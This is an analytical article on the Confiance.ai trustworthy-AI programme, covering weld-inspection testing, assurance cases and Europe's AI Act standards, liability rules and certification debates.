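AIMOS is easier to apply than a proof tool such as PyRAT, but it checks only the cases it generates. Like a robustness proof, it measures stability, not correctness, so a network passes if it accepts a cracked weld in both the sharp and the blurred photograph.

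### What has changed at the factory

In 2024 IRT SystemX reported that the partners had evaluated the programme's method from end to end for the first time, using the weld inspector as the case. It described their work on robustness, explanation and monitoring, but gave no error rates and did not report that the quality managers had changed their minds. CEA-List wrote that Renault planned to integrate AIMOS into its quality control.

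A human operator still inspected every weld when organisers launched a public competition on the problem in 2025. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* (2025) attributes this to the legal implications for the safety of car users. The aim is now for the AI to approve the clearly good welds and pass the rest to the operator. It can answer "good", "defective" or "unknown", and must answer "unknown" for any image outside the ODD, such as one in which the weld is rotated by more than 10 degrees.

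European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* gives a much better specification than "detect bad welds", but it doesn't set a testable limit on missed defects. It first requires that the system never classify a defective weld as good, which testing can't establish. Later it asks only that developers minimise such errors, without setting a limit that a system could fail to meet.

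Good accuracy might not reassure a quality manager, because only 1.4% of the about 114,000 photographs show a defective weld. A program that labeled every weld good would be right 98.6% of the time and miss every defect. Even if a network caught all of the roughly 1,600 defective welds in a fair test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/1,600, or about one defect in 500, at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers also need some of those images for training, which leaves fewer for the test.

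The "unknown" answer could help if there is a way to detect when the network's answer is uncertain. Puncc, a tool in the programme's catalogue, uses a technique called conformal prediction for this. Engineers set aside some labelled images and use them to calibrate the system's uncertainty. The system then returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one in, say, 98% of cases, as long as new images resemble the ones set aside. If the set contains both "good" and "defective", the photograph goes to the operator. But the 98% is an average over all welds, and defective welds are so rare that a system could reach it while missing every one. Engineers would have to calibrate for defective welds separately.

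*Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (European Trustworthy AI Association, 2025) reports that the competition attracted more than a thousand submissions and that the best overall score rose from 30 to 85. That score combines the cost of errors with measures such as robustness and the quality of explanations. The association does not give the share of defects that the best entry missed, which a quality manager would probably want to know first.

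### From test results to an argument

Renault's managers needed a reason to believe that all these results together meant the system was safe. *Engineering Dependable AI Systems* presents the programme's answer, a framework that models how people develop and operate a system and why they should trust it.

Engineers from the programme explain a closely related approach in *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022). An assurance case is a structured argument that a system will work as required and cause no harm. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and ends with evidence for each. For the weld inspector, the main claim might be that the network is robust. One smaller claim would be that it is robust to blur, and the AIMOS results could support this, assuming the factory's cameras never blur an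 image more than the testers did.

To find the claims that need evidence, engineers first model their own work. For each activity, they record what it produces, what properties the product should have and how the activity can go wrong. For example, someone who labels photographs may mark a defective weld as good, so the team needs evidence that the labels are correct, such as a second check by an expert. Adeljouma and colleagues also planned a software workbench in which engineers could compare different ways of arguing for the same claim and see the limits of each. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois, 2024) later modelled the engineering activities that this workbench should support, using a robustness evaluation as an example.

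This part of Confiance.ai is closest to Terrier's earlier field. In Accord|UML, models connected requirements to code. Here they connect claims about a network to the tests that support them, which restores some of the traceability that machine learning lacks. Engineers still can't justify an individual weight, but they can show why they ran each test and what they concluded from it. Braunschweig and colleagues expected the major challenge to be connecting the safety requirements of a whole system with technical solutions for a single component.

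### How strong are the results?

In *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques*, Mangeant (2025) counts 13 industrial cases, more than 50 software components, more than 130 guides and methods, and 85 scientific publications from the Confiance.ai programme. One component, TADkit, lets engineers combine more than ten methods for finding anomalies in data recorded over time. CEA helped develop it, according to IRT SystemX's *A driving force for responsible AI to transform the industry of tomorrow* (2025).

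One of the clearest successes was at Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles for its inventory. The system made mistakes at night and in rain or snow. The engineers left the counting network unchanged and cleaned up its input images, removing raindrops and snowflakes and using generative AI to turn night scenes into day scenes. SystemX reports precision above 98%, but gives neither the earlier figure nor the number of images. The method also adds a second network that could introduce errors, for instance by erasing a bottle along with the snow. That risk is tolerable in an inventory, where a wrong count costs money, but using the same method in a car would require much stronger evidence.

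Braunschweig and colleagues write that the programme's first year concentrated on applications of low criticality, such as those where a human stays in the loop. They did not expect companies to put the features, many of which were still prototypes, into critical systems soon. Thales later applied the programme's method to detecting objects in aerial images, and SystemX described even that work as "initial steps" towards industrial use.

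Nearly all these reports come from organisations that ran the programme or supplied its cases. Mangeant, for example, was the programme's president and is now Air Liquide's head of data and AI. Mangeant lists no certified product among the outcomes, although certification was one of the original aims. The programme also expected partners to try the tools internally on products too confidential to share, so outsiders would have no way to check the results. Braunschweig and colleagues thought these tests might be almost more useful than the shared ones, because they would show whether the methods worked on cases they had not been designed for.

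There are some signs that the methods have outlasted the funding. Thales (2026) has published its own engineering process for trustworthy AI, covering design, development and deployment, and describes Confiance.ai as a pioneer of such methods. This is evidence of interest from a founding member, but adoption by companies outside the programme would be more convincing.

The largest gap is generative AI. IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024) acknowledges that Confiance.ai did not address it, though some results, such as those on image generation, still apply. The partners had planned their work around networks with a narrow task, such as judging a weld. It is much harder to write an operational design domain (ODD) for a chatbot, which may receive any question a user can type.

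### The successors

Two organisations now share the work. One of them, the European Trustworthy AI Association, maintains the tools and methods and publishes them under open-source licences, so engineers outside the programme can at least test them. It also trains engineers and contributes to European and international standards. Six of its 13 founding members (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) led a year of preparation before the association was set up in Brussels in September 2025. By November it had more than 30 members, including research laboratories in Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada.

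CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), a 48-month project that SystemX announced in June 2026, will carry out new research on generative and hybrid AI. Hybrid AI combines neural networks with physical models or explicit rules. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) describes three of about ten planned cases: a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, a system that helps air traffic controllers assign runways, and one that suggests routes for ships. The project will use the chatbot to test whether methods developed for welds and aerial photographs can be extended to language models. Neither the CEA nor Renault is among the nine partners named at the launch, but the project is open to new members.

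## Why does Terrier say there is no trust without regulation, and what has Europe delivered?

Confiance.ai gave engineers ways to measure a neural network, but it had no authority to decide how good the results must be before the network goes into service. Terrier thinks regulation has to set that standard.

In the 2023 paper, Terrier argues that trust in a critical system comes from certification, which requires standards. Existing standards fit machine learning badly because its specifications are loose and engineers can't trace weights to requirements. He concludes that AI needs its own qualification standards, and therefore regulation adapted to it. He complains that AI researchers neglect both standards and regulation, without which nobody can certify any level of safety, "whether the systems are slightly or very critical".

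### Does each step follow?

Passengers can't inspect a flight control system and have to rely on an authority that can. Trust in critical uses therefore does depend on something like certification. But an employee who doubts the total from Air Liquide's bottle counter can recount the bottles. The paper's title, *No Trust without regulation!*, is too broad for such cases. European law also takes a narrower view. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and the law places almost no duties on their suppliers.

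Certification depends on standards because, without them, inspection bodies can test the same property in different ways. Suppose two bodies test whether a pedestrian detector is robust. One changes the brightness of its test images by up to 1%, and the other by up to 10%. The same detector may pass one test and fail the other, so a certificate means little until the two bodies agree on a test.

The step from standards to regulation is the weakest in Terrier's argument. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, before the EU's AI law was in force. But according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the new law, so companies can't use it to show that they comply. Engineers can evidently write a standard without a law, but a law gives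 it legal effect and gives reluctant companies a reason to follow it. In his December 2022 lecture slides, *Responsable development of AI for industry and society*, Terrier puts regulation before standardisation, which is the order Europe followed.

### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. A system generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as AI in a surgical robot, or if its use is on a list that includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating people's credit. Many of the listed uses threaten people's rights more than their lives, so the Act covers far more than the critical systems Terrier mostly writes about.

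A company that supplies a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- use suitable data to train and test it
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- explain how to use the system and make it possible for people to oversee it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

"Appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to check. Harmonised standards are meant to provide something checkable, as the 100-millisecond limit did for the speed regulator. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system developed in accordance with it is legally presumed to conform, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre explains. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by its own means that it meets the duty. A standard for every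 sector can hardly set one accuracy limit for both surgical robots and exam scoring, so it may instead specify how to choose a measure, justify a limit and document the test.

Terrier notes in his slides that the 2021 proposal relied on self-assessment for uses that European law did not already govern. The final Act keeps self-assessment for most uses on the list, so a firm that sells software for sorting job applications can check its own compliance. Europe regulates these systems but does not require certification in Terrier's sense, which is a formal finding by an outside body, as for an aircraft.

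The CEA has tried to influence the standards. It takes part in ISO and CEN-CENELEC committees and joined Adra-e, a European project for the AI, data and robotics communities. Terrier says the CEA worked closely with the Commission and the standards bodies through Adra-e to monitor and recommend AI standards and regulations. The paper doesn't identify any standard or clause that came from the CEA, so its influence is hard to judge.

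### Late standards and moved deadlines

On one of the 2022 slides, Terrier dates the Commission's request for harmonised standards to October 2022 and the standards themselves to December 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission did not make the request until May 2023, and it set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

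The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 22 months after the date on Terrier's slide, and the other standards were still in development.

EN 18286 sets requirements for a supplier's quality management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The British standards body BSI says the Act requires such a system to cover design, data, risk, testing, documentation, changes and monitoring after sale. This should help with traceability, because a company has to record who did what and why. But the standard concerns how a company works, and it doesn't specify how much blur a weld-inspection system must tolerate or what proof of robustness an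 authority would accept. Terrier and Confiance.ai found those questions the hardest.

Lawmakers responded to the delay by moving the deadlines. An amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards, and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. This supports Terrier's view that regulation and standards depend on each other, since the EU had a law but could not apply it on time.

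### Who pays when AI causes harm?

The subtitle of Terrier's paper mentions liability, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The 2022 slides list AI liability as part of a "global policy", alongside ethics, regulation and technical standards.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI prove that someone was at fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

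The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that a defect is likely.

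Safety regulation can also make it easier for victims to win compensation when someone breaks a rule, a benefit that Terrier's argument leaves out. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it offers little to job applicants unfairly rejected by a program.

### Aviation writes its own rules

Aviation illustrates Terrier's argument in a field where certification already exists. The AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, under which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft. EASA has set out its approach in a roadmap and a concept paper on trustworthy AI. Two industry groups, EUROCAE's WG-114 in Europe and SAE's G-34 in the United States, work together on AS6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI.

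Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* describes a process designed to fit such standards. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. For machine learning, Thales uses two Vs in a row, which form a W.

In the first V, engineers write requirements for the AI component and define its operational design domain (ODD) by refining the aircraft's operating conditions and analysing the data. Comparing the two can reveal gaps, such as a training set with no night images for an aircraft that must land at night. The engineers then train the network and verify it on development computers.

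In the second V, they install the network on the aircraft's hardware and run the earlier tests again. They also measure its memory use, its power consumption and the longest time it can take to produce an output. These steps address Terrier's warning that moving a network to an embedded chip can undermine earlier checks, though repeating tests doesn't prove that an earlier mathematical proof still holds.

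In his slides, Terrier says that AI based on data or knowledge breaks all the principles of assuring conformity. But knowledge-based AI is not always a problem for certifiers. Thales points out that companies have already certified systems containing simple rule-based AI under existing standards, and that only more complex reasoning systems need a new approach.

The 2026 amendments extend this sector-by-sector approach to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved the machinery regulation into the same part of the Act as aviation law to avoid overlapping rules. Specialists in a product can write more precise tests than a committee covering every sector, but the approach may subject similar AI components to different rules.

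### Objections to relying on regulation and standards

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and just buy time. Banks, which use AI to rate credit, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Terrier is optimistic about adapting existing methods, but his own paper lends some support to the charge of overregulation, since it describes the engineering of dependable AI as "still in its infancy".

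Civil society groups disagree and have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Deadlines give companies a reason to pay for better methods. But a firm that spent money to be ready by August 2026 has seen slower competitors gain 16 months, and may be less willing to prepare early next time.

Another objection is that companies have too much influence over the standards they must meet. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. In aviation, Thales co-chairs WG-114 with Airbus, and both firms would have to follow the standards it produces.

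The usual reply is that these firms have the expertise and that others can take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that consumers were represented, but not how often their views prevailed, which outsiders still find hard to judge. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of transparency with the Commission in late November.

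A system can also meet every rule and still be unsafe. One reason, according to Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of science at the CEA, in Les Défis du CEA's *Vers l’IA de demain* (2022), is that no satisfactory mathematical theory describes how deep learning systems work. Engineers therefore can't rigorously show that a system will never leave its permitted limits. Grinbaum concludes that learning systems always carry some risk, but that engineers can test and compare them. Engineers have since used tools such as PyRAT to prove specific properties of small networks, but Grinbaum's point still applies to large ones.

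Certification has never meant zero risk for conventional systems either, and rules can improve after accidents. Terrier's slides quote a recommendation, made after a Tesla crash, that manufacturers restrict automated driving to the conditions for which they designed it. A standard can require a car to monitor whether it is within those conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), though someone still has to define the ODD correctly.

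### European values and general-purpose models

In the 2022 magazine, Terrier says concern for trustworthy AI fits Europe's social values and calls Europe a pioneer. Terrier also saw concerns converging across the Atlantic, citing a December 2021 workshop with American scientists. However, Terrier's slides from later in 2022 describe other countries as still at the stage of recommendations, giving the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST as an example. Uuk reports that in November 2026 Brussels was still hoping for a global AI deal.

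The slides and the 2023 paper barely cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Terrier gave the lecture nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the slides only list "Mega Models" among recent breakthroughs. The paper doesn't explain how to certify a model that people can use for almost anything.

Europe has not filled this gap with standards. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

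### Less data, smaller models

Terrier also said in 2022 that AI was reaching the limits of what "blind and massive" data collection could offer. This has not held up as a general forecast, because developers have since made language models far more capable with enormous training sets. But Terrier's reason still holds in many factories. Data on accidents and failures are naturally scarce, as Renault found with its defective welds, and a company can't break mooring lines just to collect more examples.

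Terrier's answer is "frugal" AI, which needs less data, computing power and energy. Much of it would run inside cars and machines instead of in a distant data centre. The slides mention techniques that make models 10 to 100 times smaller. CEA-List's *Bringing powerful, trusted AI to industry and society* suggests using such models on satellites, which could analyse their own photographs and send only the relevant ones to Earth.

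Speed is another reason to keep computing local. Terrier calculates that a signal needs more than 3 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 kilometres away, even at the speed of light. The round trip takes about 6.7 milliseconds, which would leave a speed regulator with a 10-millisecond cycle little time to compute. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the round trip would take the whole cycle.

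Local computing can also protect privacy. Terrier's slides describe an experiment in which each car in a fleet used its own data to train a model that estimated its speed from its vibrations. The researchers then combined the models without collecting the raw recordings, a method called federated learning. The combined model was more robust, and retraining it in each car made it more accurate for that car. The slides give no error rates, so the size of the gain is unknown.

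PEPR IA, the national research programme that Terrier co-directs for the CEA, combines these interests. Its budget is €73 million for 2023 to 2029, or about €12 million a year, close to Confiance.ai's annual budget. CNRS divides the work into three areas: frugal and embedded AI, distributed and trustworthy AI, and the mathematical foundations of AI. The mathematical work could eventually matter most for certification, because it addresses the missing theory that Grinbaum described.
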